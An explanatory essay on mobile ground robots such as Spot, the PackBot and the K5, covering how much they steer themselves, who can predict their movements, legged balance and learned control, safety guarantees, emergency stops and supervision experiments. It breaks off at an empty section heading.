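# How autonomy in mobile ground robots affects predictability, accountability and human control

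## Ground robots, legs and degrees of self-direction

A mobile ground robot is a machine that travels on wheels, tracks or legs to do jobs such as carrying a camera into a building, handling a suspected bomb or patrolling a car park. Scholars disagree about what exactly counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023), a paper on how American law should treat police robots, uses a broad definition called "sense, think, act". Under this definition, a robot takes in its surroundings through sensors, processes what it has sensed, and acts on the world. A patrol robot, for example, detects a parked car with its cameras, computes a path round it and turns its wheels to follow that path.

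The definition leaves open how much of the thinking a person does. A person does nearly all of it for a remotely driven tracked robot such as the PackBot 525, which appears in the New York City Police Department's policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026). The robot is about three feet long, weighs about 58 pounds and runs on two tracks. A trained officer at the scene drives it with a joystick and a rugged tablet. The tablet sends the officer's commands over an encrypted radio link, and the robot's computer converts them into a speed for each track. Equal speeds drive the robot straight, and unequal speeds turn it. The officer watches live video from the robot's cameras and corrects its course. The robot therefore depends on the officer to decide how to respond to what the cameras show, and on the radio link to carry video one way and commands the other.

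### Four degrees of self-direction

Autonomy, or self-direction, is the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out a scale from teleoperation to full autonomy, and Isaacs and colleagues drew on it to classify police robots. Four degrees of autonomy are relevant to this section.

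In teleoperation, a person drives the robot from a distance while watching through its cameras, as with the PackBot. In assisted teleoperation, a person still drives, but the robot handles part of the task, such as avoiding a collision when the user steers it towards an obstacle. In supervisory control, the operator sends the robot to a location instead of driving it, monitors its progress, and overrides it or sets a new objective if necessary. In executive control, the operator sets only the goal, such as patrolling a site, and the robot carries it out without supervision.

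The most immediate effect of greater autonomy is that the robot needs less attention. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study of workplaces, contrasts a teleoperated robot, which needs its operator for the whole task, with a delivery robot that can take orders at intervals and work unwatched in between. A supervisor's power to stop a robot can be much wider than the power to redirect it. *Hector UI* (2025) describes the control software for a rescue and inspection robot. The operator sees the planned path and a list of tasks with their status, and can pause or stop the mission at any time. The software may also prompt the operator to confirm that a detected shape is a victim. But the operator has to halt the mission before changing it or making the robot do something outside its current program.

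Supervisory and executive control differ in whether anyone is watching the robot. If a guard who has been monitoring a patrol on a screen goes to lunch, the robot moves from supervisory to executive control with no change to its software. The degree of self-direction therefore depends partly on how people work with the robot, so a buyer cannot determine it from the specification sheet alone.

Researchers also use "teleoperated" in different ways. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a study of remotely operated robots on rough ground, classes supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation, even though the robot does the primary navigation. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) reserves "fully tele-operated" for robots whose operator controls every function directly over a data link. The same robot could be called teleoperated under the first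 usage and largely autonomous under the second, so readers can't tell from the word "teleoperated" alone whether the operator or the robot picks the path.

One robot can have different degrees of self-direction for different tasks. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) describes two modes for Spot, the American company's four-legged robot. In manual mode, an operator drives using camera images. In an automatic mode called Autowalk, Spot repeats a route an operator has recorded. The degree of self-direction can also vary within a single trip. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers reported an update that let Spot open doors with its arm during Autowalk missions. Before that, Spot could walk the route by itself, but a remote operator had to take over at a closed door. Spot's obstacle avoidance covers only its body and legs, so a person driving it with the arm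 extended has to keep the arm clear of furniture without that help.

Some researchers have concluded that one scale of autonomy is not enough. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) distinguishes several forms of autonomy, and separates human involvement while the robot is running from human involvement beforehand. This separation is useful for describing Autowalk, where nobody steers during the mission but a person chose every corridor in advance. The four-step scale is still good enough for most purposes, as long as it is applied task by task.

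### Legs and navigation are separate properties

A robot's legs are not a sign that it directs itself, though people readily take them for one. In April 2023, the New York police presented two kinds of robot together: the K5, a patrol robot from the Californian company Knightscope, and Spot, which the department calls "Digidog". NCJA's *NYPD to Use More Robot Dogs Despite Criticism* reported that the wheeled K5 moved autonomously, while the four-legged Digidogs were remote-controlled. Digital Trends' *Robots deployed to assist New York City police* describes the K5 as five feet tall and wheeled, with a top speed of 3 mph and no ability to handle stairs. The NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) lists a seven-month pilot of an "autonomous security robot" from April 2023.

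Legged robots can also navigate by themselves. In 2019, *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* reported that robots able to search a bounded area and alert an operator to a find were still only experimental. Boston Dynamics has since made security patrol a standard mission for Spot. According to The Robot Report, when Spot detects a person on such a patrol, it pauses, switches on its lights, takes ordinary and thermal pictures and triggers an alert. Real machines therefore exist for all four combinations of body and navigation.

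| Body | A person navigates | The robot navigates |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels or tracks | PackBot 525, which an officer drives with a joystick | Knightscope K5 on patrol |
| Legs | Spot as the NYPD's "Digidog", which an officer drives with a joystick | Spot on an Autowalk security patrol |

The table sorts machines only by who steers while they move. Spot appears in both cells of the bottom row, so a machine's body does not determine its column. People still make a good deal of the decisions in the right-hand column. An operator records Spot's route, and a police officer was to accompany the K5.

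Legs do require one kind of automation. Spot has three motors in each leg, twelve in all, and no driver could work them individually. A locomotion controller, the software that turns a command such as "walk forward" into joint movements, has to place the feet and keep the robot balanced. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that in legged robots generally, this software sends new targets to the motors about 50 to 200 times a second. A hand-driven Digidog is therefore a case of assisted teleoperation, in which the officer decides where the robot goes and the software decides where each foot lands. The NYPD's description of the machine as manually operated is accurate for navigation but does not cover every movement.

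### What legs add and what they cost

Compared with wheels, legs let a robot step over obstacles and climb stairs, and they act as an adjustable suspension. Frey and colleagues add that a legged robot can steady itself on a small footprint, which helps in places built for people. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* lists the limits for one version of Spot: steps up to 300 mm high, slopes up to 30 degrees, and stairs that meet ordinary American building standards.

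Legs have a smaller advantage over tracks than over wheels. The PackBot and the Avatar, a 25-pound tracked robot that the NYPD also uses, can both climb stairs and cross uneven ground. The PackBot reaches 5.8 mph against Digidog's 3.5, and the Avatar, at 24 by 15 inches, takes up far less floor than the four-foot Digidog. Boston Dynamics claims in a sales brochure, *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023), that Spot is easier to operate than tracked and wheeled robots, but gives no measurements there. The claim is plausible for stairs and rubble, because Spot's locomotion controller takes over work that the driver of a tracked robot has to do by eye, but establishing it would require a comparison between operators.

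The most basic drawback of legs is that the robot can fall over. The NYPD lists stairs, inclines, slippery surfaces, cords and loss of signal among the possible causes of a fall. The motors must work continuously to keep a legged robot standing. A tracked robot that loses power on a level floor stays where it is, whereas Spot sinks to the ground, and on a slope or staircase it may tip over. This complicates the use of the emergency stop, because pressing it can cause a fall.

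Legs also limit how long the robot can work. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives a typical running time of about 90 minutes, or about 60 when Spot is powering extra equipment. Frey and colleagues report that the larger commercial quadrupeds have a battery life of 90 minutes to six hours and a range of 4 to 20 km, and that they cost $30,000 to $90,000 as of 2025.

Police robots have cost more than that. *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024), a University of Michigan policy memo, gives a retail price of roughly $75,000 for Spot. It reports $278,000 for the one that the Los Angeles City Council approved in 2023 as a donation from the Los Angeles Police Foundation, and about $750,000 for New York's two with supporting technology. Attachments and support presumably account for much of the difference. Price is the drawback most likely to shrink, as small quadrupeds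 now start at $2,700.

### Three questions about predictability

How predictable a robot is depends on who is trying to predict it. Designers, operators and bystanders know different things about the machine and need to foresee different things, so it helps to assess predictability separately for each group.

Even when designers cannot predict a robot's exact movements, they may be able to set limits that it will stay within. Boston Dynamics warns in the Spot manual that the final position of the legs and arm after an emergency stop is not predictable, because it depends on the robot's pose at that instant. The company can still estimate the space the robot will need, and tells operators to allow at least 1.2 metres in front and behind and 2 metres to each side. Such limits are harder to set for walking in general. Frey and colleagues call the verification and certification of legged robots'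 control software an open problem, with a substantial gap between what the machines can do and what anyone can formally guarantee. The surroundings add to the difficulty. McDonald and Yu, engineers on the Spot team, write in *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models* that they can plan for stairs or forklifts but that many other obstacles are difficult to predict. They therefore added AI models with broad training in interpreting images. This may well make the robot behave more sensibly around unfamiliar objects, but it also gives the designer another component whose outputs are hard to list in advance.

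A driver with a joystick is surely best placed to predict which direction the robot will take next, but can still be surprised by how its body moves. Boston Dynamics warns of unpredictable leg movements when Spot recovers from a stumble, and of sudden accelerations when something knocks it, none of which the driver commands. A supervisor who can see the planned path on a screen, as in *Hector UI*, may know better where the robot will be in a minute than a driver who is choosing the route along the way.

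Bystanders, meaning anyone near the robot who does not control it, have no operator's screen to consult, so they depend on the robot's posture, motion, lights or sounds to show what it is doing and about to do. *The ANEMONE*, a framework for evaluating how well people recognise a robot's actions and intentions, treats that recognition as a possible precondition for even basic social interaction with robots. Self-direction may matter less to bystanders than one would expect, because a teleoperated robot dog and a self-steering one can look the same from the pavement if the operator is out of sight.

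The same robot can be more predictable to some people than to others. An operator may easily foresee a robot's patrol along a recorded route, while a passer-by may find it baffling. The designer of a teleoperated robot can predict very little about where it will go, because that depends on whoever holds the controls.

### Accountability, control and two common claims

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain what the robot did and to bear the consequences. Either part can be met without the other. A police department might pay compensation for an injury without being able to explain why the robot moved as it did. It might also have a complete technical explanation even though no one is required to bear the consequences.

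Human control, in the ordinary sense, means that a person can direct, correct or stop the robot. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires the robot's behaviour to respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it. Isaacs and colleagues cite predictions that one officer could eventually supervise dozens of patrol robots. The officer would have a stop button for each robot, and so control in the ordinary sense, but it is much less clear whether they could follow each robot's actions well enough to meet the stricter standard.

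The evidence in the following sections bears on two common claims about self-direction. The first is that more autonomous robots are less predictable. This is plausible because a joystick command has an obvious result, while software that reacts to sensor data may react to something nobody thought of. But predictability for the designer, the operator and the bystander are three separate claims, and there is no reason to assume that they are all true or all false.

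The other claim is that more autonomy means less accountability. When an officer drives a robot into someone, it is clear who was at the controls, but when a patrol robot does it, the manufacturer, the programmer, the department and the absent supervisor can each blame the others. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Responsibility can also be unclear when a robot has no autonomy. Isaacs and colleagues note that an armed, remotely controlled robot lets several officers watch from a distance and share in the decision to use force, which could weaken each one's sense of personal culpability. They also acknowledge that a group in a calmer setting might make better decisions, and they call for more study.

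## Engineering analysis of how a robot will move

Whether autonomy makes a robot less predictable depends partly on which decisions the robot makes itself. A walking robot runs several control programs at once, and a person can do the work of some of them but not others. Physics determines much of that division, regardless of what the manufacturer or buyer prefers.

### The layers of control

Frey and colleagues divide a legged robot's software into layers that run at different speeds. At the bottom, actuator controllers adjust the motors about 200 to 1,000 times a second. Above them, the locomotion controller updates 50 to 200 times a second. Scene understanding, planning and navigation update fewer than 30 times a second, because they need more computation and a route rarely goes out of date within a fraction of a second.

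Suppose an operator pushes a joystick to ask for half a metre per second forwards. The locomotion controller reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body, and computes a target angle for every joint. The actuator controllers then turn each target into a torque, or turning force. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* gives the formula for Spot, which in simplified notation is:

torque = k₁ × (target angle − measured angle) + k₂ × (target speed − measured speed) + any extra torque requested

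The joint behaves like a damped spring. The further it is from its target, the harder the motor pulls, and the second term keeps the joint from overshooting. A few hundredths of a second later, the joint gets a new target and the cycle starts again.

The operator controls only the top layer of this cycle. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* lists commands that make Spot right itself, sit, stand, move to a position, move at a given velocity, stop and power off. An operator can also tilt the body while Spot stands, but none of these commands sets where a foot lands. Developers with a special licence can command the joints directly, but for complex behaviour Boston Dynamics advises them to stream commands 100 to 333 times a second, which only a program can do. A person can therefore control the lower layers only by writing a program before the walk.

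China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, give figures for the same layers. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a joint control cycle of at most 1 millisecond, and require the robot to compute whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds and update its posture estimate at least 200 times a second. E Lei, whose organisation led drafting of the motion section, told the newspaper that a humanoid below 200 updates a second can barely move, or moves awkwardly.

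### Why a person cannot balance a walking robot remotely

A legged robot is statically stable, and will not tip, if a plumb line from its centre of mass lands inside an outline drawn round all the feet touching the floor. Frey and colleagues report that early walking machines kept to this rule. They also mention the General Electric Walking Truck, a hydraulic machine for heavy loads, as an early teleoperated legged platform. In principle, a person can control the legs of a statically stable machine because it stays upright while they decide how to move it.

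Most modern quadrupeds give up this margin when they move quickly. In a trot, the robot lifts two diagonally opposite feet together. The other two feet form a line on the floor instead of an area, so the body starts to tip about that line until the next pair of feet lands. Staying upright by stepping in time to stop each fall is called dynamic balance.

An inverted pendulum, which is a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the floor, shows how much time there is. For a small tilt θ and a weight at height h, gravity makes the tilt accelerate in proportion to itself:

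θ″ = (g/h) θ

One part of the solution grows as e^(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g). With the weight at a height of 0.5 m, about the body height of a large quadruped, τ is roughly 0.23 seconds. An error therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.23 seconds until something corrects it.

A remote operator's correction arrives late. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing a stick by eye. Assuming the video and radio link add 0.25 seconds, though this will vary with the equipment, the total delay is 0.55 seconds. In that time the error grows by a factor of e^(0.55/0.23), or about eleven. A one-degree lean becomes a lean of about eleven degrees before the operator's correction, which was based on the one-degree lean, reaches the legs.

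The elevenfold figure applies to a robot that is already tipping. A lean that starts from rest grows about half as much over the same period, because part of the solution to the equation of motion decays. The factor also drops to between five and six when the weight is 1 m high, as in a humanoid, because a taller pendulum tips more slowly, just as a long stick is easier to balance on the palm than a pencil. The pendulum model leaves out most of what legs can do, and Leong and Doyle call even their own stick model grossly oversimplified.

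Leong and Doyle prove that delay sets a minimum on how much any controller, however skilled, amplifies sensing errors in the worst case. For a light stick watched at the right height, the minimum is e^(delay/τ). This is about 2.6 for a person with a 0.3-second delay and a stick of effective length 1 m, and about 11 for the remote operator of a half-metre-high robot. With a locomotion controller that updates every 20 milliseconds, an error grows by only 9% between corrections.

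A person cannot balance a dynamically walking robot from a distance, so the robot's own software has to do it. Because a trotting robot keeps its balance mainly by where it puts its feet, the software also has to choose the footholds. This is why even a "remote-controlled" robot such as the NYPD's Digidog picks its own.

A quadruped standing with all four feet on level ground is statically stable, so the pendulum calculation does not apply. An operator who is worried about what the robot will do next can usually stop it and take as long as necessary to decide. However, the motors still have to hold the legs stiff, so the robot can collapse if someone cuts the power.

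### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

Engineers used to design walking by hand. They wrote a simplified physical model of the robot, which a computer used to plan a few steps ahead. Frey and colleagues report that the models had to be simple enough to run in real time, which limited how well the robots handled unexpected conditions. The most common method now is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well.

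Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe one such training process from start to finish in *PROOF*. Their robot is the Go2, a small quadruped from the Chinese company Unitree. Its controller is a neural network that receives a velocity command, recent readings of the joints and of the body's rotation, and a map of the height of the ground nearby. It outputs a target angle for each joint fifty times a second.

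The main reward measures how closely the robot follows the command. On ordinary ground it is

r = exp(−[(commanded forward speed − actual)² + (commanded sideways speed − actual)²] / σ²)

which equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls towards 0 as it deviates, with σ setting the tolerance. Other terms encourage smooth movement and low energy use, and penalise feet that scrape against edges. On obstacle courses, Wang and colleagues relaxed the forward part of the reward so that the robot could briefly exceed the commanded speed and build up momentum for a jump. This was a sensible choice for crossing gaps. It also means that the designers deliberately taught the robot to depart from the operator's command in some places, and an operator who had not read the paper would have no reason to expect it.

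The robot then practises in a physics simulator. Wang and colleagues used slopes, stairs, beams, gaps and platforms at ten levels of difficulty, moving the simulated robot up a level when it crossed the terrain and down when it made too little progress. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, trained 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for about 590 million steps, which at 50 steps a second equals over four months of continuous walking for a single robot.

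No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the simulation at random, a technique called domain randomisation. They might change the floor friction, the motor strength or the timing of a shove from the side. A controller that performs well across all these versions has a good chance of coping with the real world, because the real world is in effect one more version. According to Frey and colleagues, however, the controller learns an average solution that does not quite suit any particular robot or place.

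The last step is to move the controller onto hardware. A real Go2 has no perfect height map, so Wang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first using pictures from a simulated depth camera. They added blind spots, false reflections and a 0.05-second lag to the simulated camera. Both stages together took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. When Wang and colleagues ran the second network on the real robot, it crossed gaps, platforms and narrow beams.

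The engineers choose the score and the practice conditions, and the optimisation produces the walking without anyone specifying where a foot should go. The engineers can read every number in the finished network, but this does not give them a short description of what it will do.

### Robust behaviour that is hard to bound

Controllers trained this way can keep a robot walking when its camera fails. Wang and colleagues blocked or scrambled the simulated camera and sent the robot over five kinds of ordinary terrain, including stairs. It crossed each one in 95 to 100 of 100 attempts because it had learned to ignore bad images and walk by feel. A comparison version whose first network had never been trained without vision failed every attempt on all five. The robustness depended on the designers having anticipated that kind of failure.

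Good averages can also hide rare failures. Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics, the Swiss manufacturer of the quadruped ANYmal, gave the robot more practice in situations that a learned model rated as dangerous. On a demanding mix of simulated terrain, the robot then failed in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative method. On real ANYmal robots, the approach reduced lower-leg collisions by 63%. These gains are useful, but a 4.8% failure rate is still too high to ignore the possibility of a fall, at least on terrain that hard.

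Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, show most clearly that ordinary testing can miss failures. They ran four standard push tests on a simple walking controller for a simulated ANYmal, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. They then trained a second network, rewarding it for making the robot fall and limiting it to the same range of forces. It made the robot fall every time by pushing at moments when the robot was vulnerable.

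Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a much more robust controller, which had been used in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The attacking network could change the velocity commands and corrupt the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to three degrees. These changes toppled the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real machine, but not when the orientation error was limited to two degrees. Errors of nearly three degrees do occur in practice, as the team found when it measured them on the real robot walking across a flat indoor floor.

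People are poor at finding such weaknesses by trial and error. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use joysticks to push over the simpler simulated robot, and only three succeeded in the five minutes allowed.

The experiment shows that a controller can have failures well inside the range of conditions in which random tests find none. It does not measure how often those failures would happen in use, because real sensor errors and bumps are not coordinated to make the robot fail, and the worst sequence may almost never occur by chance. After the team retrained the tougher controller against the attacks, it withstood new ones with orientation errors of up to five degrees. *SafeFall* (2025) reports that real falls by humanoids typically result from several faults at once, such as a foot that slips during a control delay. An engineer who tests each fault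 separately could miss all of these combinations.

The simulator is another source of unexpected behavior. Reinforcement learning exploits whatever earns a high score, including errors in the simulated physics. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a simulated quadruped that made progress with movements the real hardware could not safely perform, after its designers had removed the operating limits. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a more extreme case, in which a neural network trained on recordings of a walking robot replaces the physics engine. The recordings contained no falls, and the learned simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The controllers trained in them fell in all 80 physics-based test episodes.

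Conventional simulators are much better than this, but Frey and colleagues list things that simulators still cannot reproduce well, including feet tangled in vegetation and ground that gives way. *FCTS* (2026) likewise reports that controllers trained on a preset collection of terrains often fail in real surroundings. A designer can therefore be fairly confident about how a robot will walk in places similar to those it trained in, but it is much harder to tell which places are similar enough.

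### Navigation and commands in ordinary language

Navigation software generates velocity commands, and locomotion software determines how to carry them out. In the traditional approach to navigation, the robot builds a map, scores each patch of ground by how hard it would be to cross, and searches for the easiest path. An operator can look at the map and the path before the robot sets off. Learned navigation replaces some or all of these steps with neural networks. The newest systems accept instructions in ordinary language, such as to go past the table and find the bin.

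In *Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on pictures and text receives four camera views that cover the robot's whole surroundings and selects a single pixel as the next destination. A depth measurement turns the pixel into a point in space, a conventional controller drives the robot there, and the process repeats with new camera views. This split helps predictability because an operator could in principle see the chosen point before the robot moves, though the reason for the choice is harder to see.

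These systems have improved quickly. A common test called R2R-CE asks a simulated robot to follow written directions through buildings it has not seen before. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, the best 2025 system reached the goal 64.3% of the time, and their own system 66.2%. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models that had only a single camera view and four actions: forward, left, right and stop. On a sample of 100 R2R-CE episodes, the best two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, while a human tester with the same controls succeeded 94% of the time. On a second set of directions, the best model scored 89% and the tester 83%. The models are no longer far behind people, though the comparison is rough because there was only one tester.

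Tests on real robots are smaller, and the results vary with the task:

- *Navigent* (2026) tested a wheeled robot on six instructions, five times each, and it stopped within a metre of the target in 27 of 30 trials.
- *SC2-WM* (2026) reports 85% success for a Go2 over 100 trials with five repetitions each, against 70% for the system it was compared with. Success meant ending within 1.5 metres of the goal.
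- *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) had a quadruped search for objects on spoken command. It found large objects 95% of the time and small ones 65%, with 20 instructions for each group.

The trouble with small objects arose mainly because the vibration of the legs during walking blurred the camera images. Legs and self-direction are separate properties, but here the legs made self-direction less reliable. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) found a similar dependence in a benchmark that ran the same navigation algorithms on different robot bodies. Performance varied greatly between bodies, and falls accounted for 60 to 80% of a humanoid's failures.

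These success rates measure whether the robot arrived, but they are of little help in predicting whether it will take a strange route or pass too close to somebody. The failures can also be confusing to watch. Zhou and colleagues describe models that misinterpreted the directions, sometimes went back to places they had already visited, and still missed the goal. Their trials on a physical robot exposed weaknesses in the models' awareness of the robot's body and in their memory of the space around it. Commanding a robot with a sentence is easy, but it determines the robot's path much less precisely than a joystick or a recorded route does.

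### What engineers can guarantee

Control engineers have several ways to guarantee that a particular failure cannot happen under specified conditions, whereas a success rate only describes what usually happens.

One of them is the control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a chosen set of safe states. The engineer writes a function b(x) of the robot's state x, which might include its position and speed. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Let the robot's motion follow ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command to the motors. In the form that *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives, b is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region that the analysis covers,

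sup over u of [L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u] ≥ −α(b(x))

The left side is the highest rate of increase in b that the available commands can achieve. L_f b is the part due to how the robot moves by itself, and L_g b times u is the part due to the command. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the safety margin can shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the controller always picks a command that meets the condition, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

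For example, a wheeled patrol robot might have to stay at least one metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, b = d − 1. If the software can set the speed directly and α(b) is b per second, the robot may approach the wall at no more than d − 1 metres per second. The limit is 2 m/s at three metres from the wall, 0.5 m/s at one and a half metres, and zero at one metre. A small program can enforce this limit on any navigation system, including a learned one that nobody fully understands. Spot already measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and Boston Dynamics suggests that developers use this measurement to build such a barrier.

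The mathematics is reliable only if the wheels grip, the motors deliver what the software commands, and the robot knows where it is. A sensor that misses a glass wall also gives the wrong value of d. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) extends the method to robots that have only an estimate of their own state. The three-degree orientation errors that Shi and colleagues measured suggest that legged robots need this extension.

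Reachability analysis works backwards from the states that count as failures to find every state from which a bad enough disturbance could force the robot into one of them. The remaining states are safe. For a quadruped with twelve joints and a free-moving body, each state consists of 18 positions and 18 speeds. A grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁶ points, which is too many to compute, so engineers use simplified models, and the safety guarantee applies only to those models.

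Frey and colleagues report that researchers have applied barrier functions to the navigation of two-legged robots, and have used reachability analysis to reduce safety violations in learned navigation for four-legged robots. Robots can still do much more than engineers can prove they will do safely, partly because limited sensing and complicated surroundings make it hard even to define the safe states. An engineer might well be able to prove that a robot's route will stay out of a marked area, if the robot tracks the route accurately, but nobody can currently prove that a robot with a learned controller will stay on its feet on an arbitrary staircase.

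When engineers cannot prove that a robot will behave correctly, they can still use tests to put an upper limit on its failure rate. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n when n is large. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a robot falls on fewer than one staircase in 100,000 would take about 300,000 staircases without a fall.

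Small tests establish very little by this standard. The robot in *Navigent* succeeded in all five runs on three of its six tasks, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The overall result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 73% to 98%. Repetitions help less than they appear to, because runs of the same instruction in the same room are not independent.

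The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. The 1,000 push trials by Shi and colleagues support a failure rate below about 0.3% for random pushes of that kind, but the same controller failed every time when the pushes were chosen to topple it. Similarly, if a police department tests a robot in its own car park, the results apply only to similar conditions, and the department may have to repeat the trials after a software update.

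Common tests would at least make results easier to compare. A Russian technology news report from September 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), described a first international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

For most machines, the simplest safety measure is to cut the power. On level ground, this stops a wheeled robot even if its software has failed completely, so nobody needs to predict what the software would have done.

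A walking robot needs power to hold itself up. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore gives operators of Spot two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately, which the company warns will make the robot drop. With the other, the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off. This gentler stop is usually better on a staircase, but it takes longer and relies on the locomotion controller, which might be what has failed. If someone's hand is trapped in one of Spot's joints, the operator may prefer to cut power immediately.

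Spot has an electrical safety circuit that runs through any equipment on its back, and Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* warns that a break in this circuit makes the robot fall to the ground even if it is standing still.

A similar problem arises with link loss, the failure of the connection between operator and robot. Normally, a device held by the operator keeps answering coded messages from Spot, and if the answers stop for longer than a set time, Spot turns off its motors. With a short limit, a brief radio fault could make the robot fall, but a long limit leaves it running without supervision. Boston Dynamics allows limits of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, and from version 3.3 of the software, operators can run Spot without this check. The company also recommends sending movement commands that expire after a short time, so that the robot stops walking if new ones fail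 to arrive. This is safer in most places because the robot keeps its power and balance.

A robot also needs space to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, which covers another quadruped, tells operators to assume a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

The danger grows with a robot's size. *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, published by Mint, reports that some humanoids approach 200 pounds, and that people in the industry worry about one losing power and crushing somebody. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Whether this works every time depends on the software.

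### The unfinished safety standard

Existing safety standards were written for machines that stay upright without power. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed ISO 25785-1, it noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that its standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving about. The new standard is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

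The standard is not yet in force. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had reached the committee draft stage, so national bodies could comment on it and its requirements could still change. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, gave May 2028 as the target publication date. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

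The ISO standard, once published, will not cover all the robots in this field. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, and any use outside workplaces that keep the public out. A police robot dog that an officer drives down a street with a joystick is excluded on both grounds, although its software balances it in the same way as the robots the standard covers, and it can fall just as easily if it loses power.

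## Controlled experiments on supervising, predicting and blaming robots

Engineering analysis can identify the decisions that a robot has to make for itself, but finding out how well people supervise, anticipate or assign blame for those decisions takes experiments. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the robot's path or the description that participants read, and keep everything else the same, so any difference in the results probably comes from that change. These experiments lose some realism because most are short and the participants tend to be students or people who answer surveys online.

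### How supervisors lose track of a task

When people take over a task from an automated system they have been watching, they are often slower than people who have been doing the task all along. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task in which participants used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until it failed. Participants with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening in the task, took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

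Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. An operator steering a robot down a corridor has to notice a doorway in order to turn into it. If the robot steers itself, the operator sees the same video but may well not register the doorway, because they have no immediate use for it.

The part of the task that the machine takes over also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with several ways of dividing a constantly changing task between a person and a computer. Operators recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. This is discouraging for supervisory control of robots, because the supervisor leaves the robot to carry out the movement.

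Neither experiment used a mobile robot, so although they are evidence that the effect exists, they are weaker evidence of how large it would be for a guard watching a patrol on a screen. Accidents suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In a slide presentation on automation, Endsley mentions the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Someone supervising a robot could similarly assume that it is waiting for a command when it is about to resume a recorded route.

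To take back control, a supervisor has to notice the problem, work out what the robot is doing and choose a command. The Knightscope K5 has a top speed of 3 mph, or about 1.3 metres per second. If those three steps took, say, five seconds, a K5 at top speed would travel nearly seven metres before the first correction. Pressing a stop button takes less understanding than choosing a new route, so a supervisor may be able to stop a robot safely well before they could safely drive it.

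### How many robots one person can supervise

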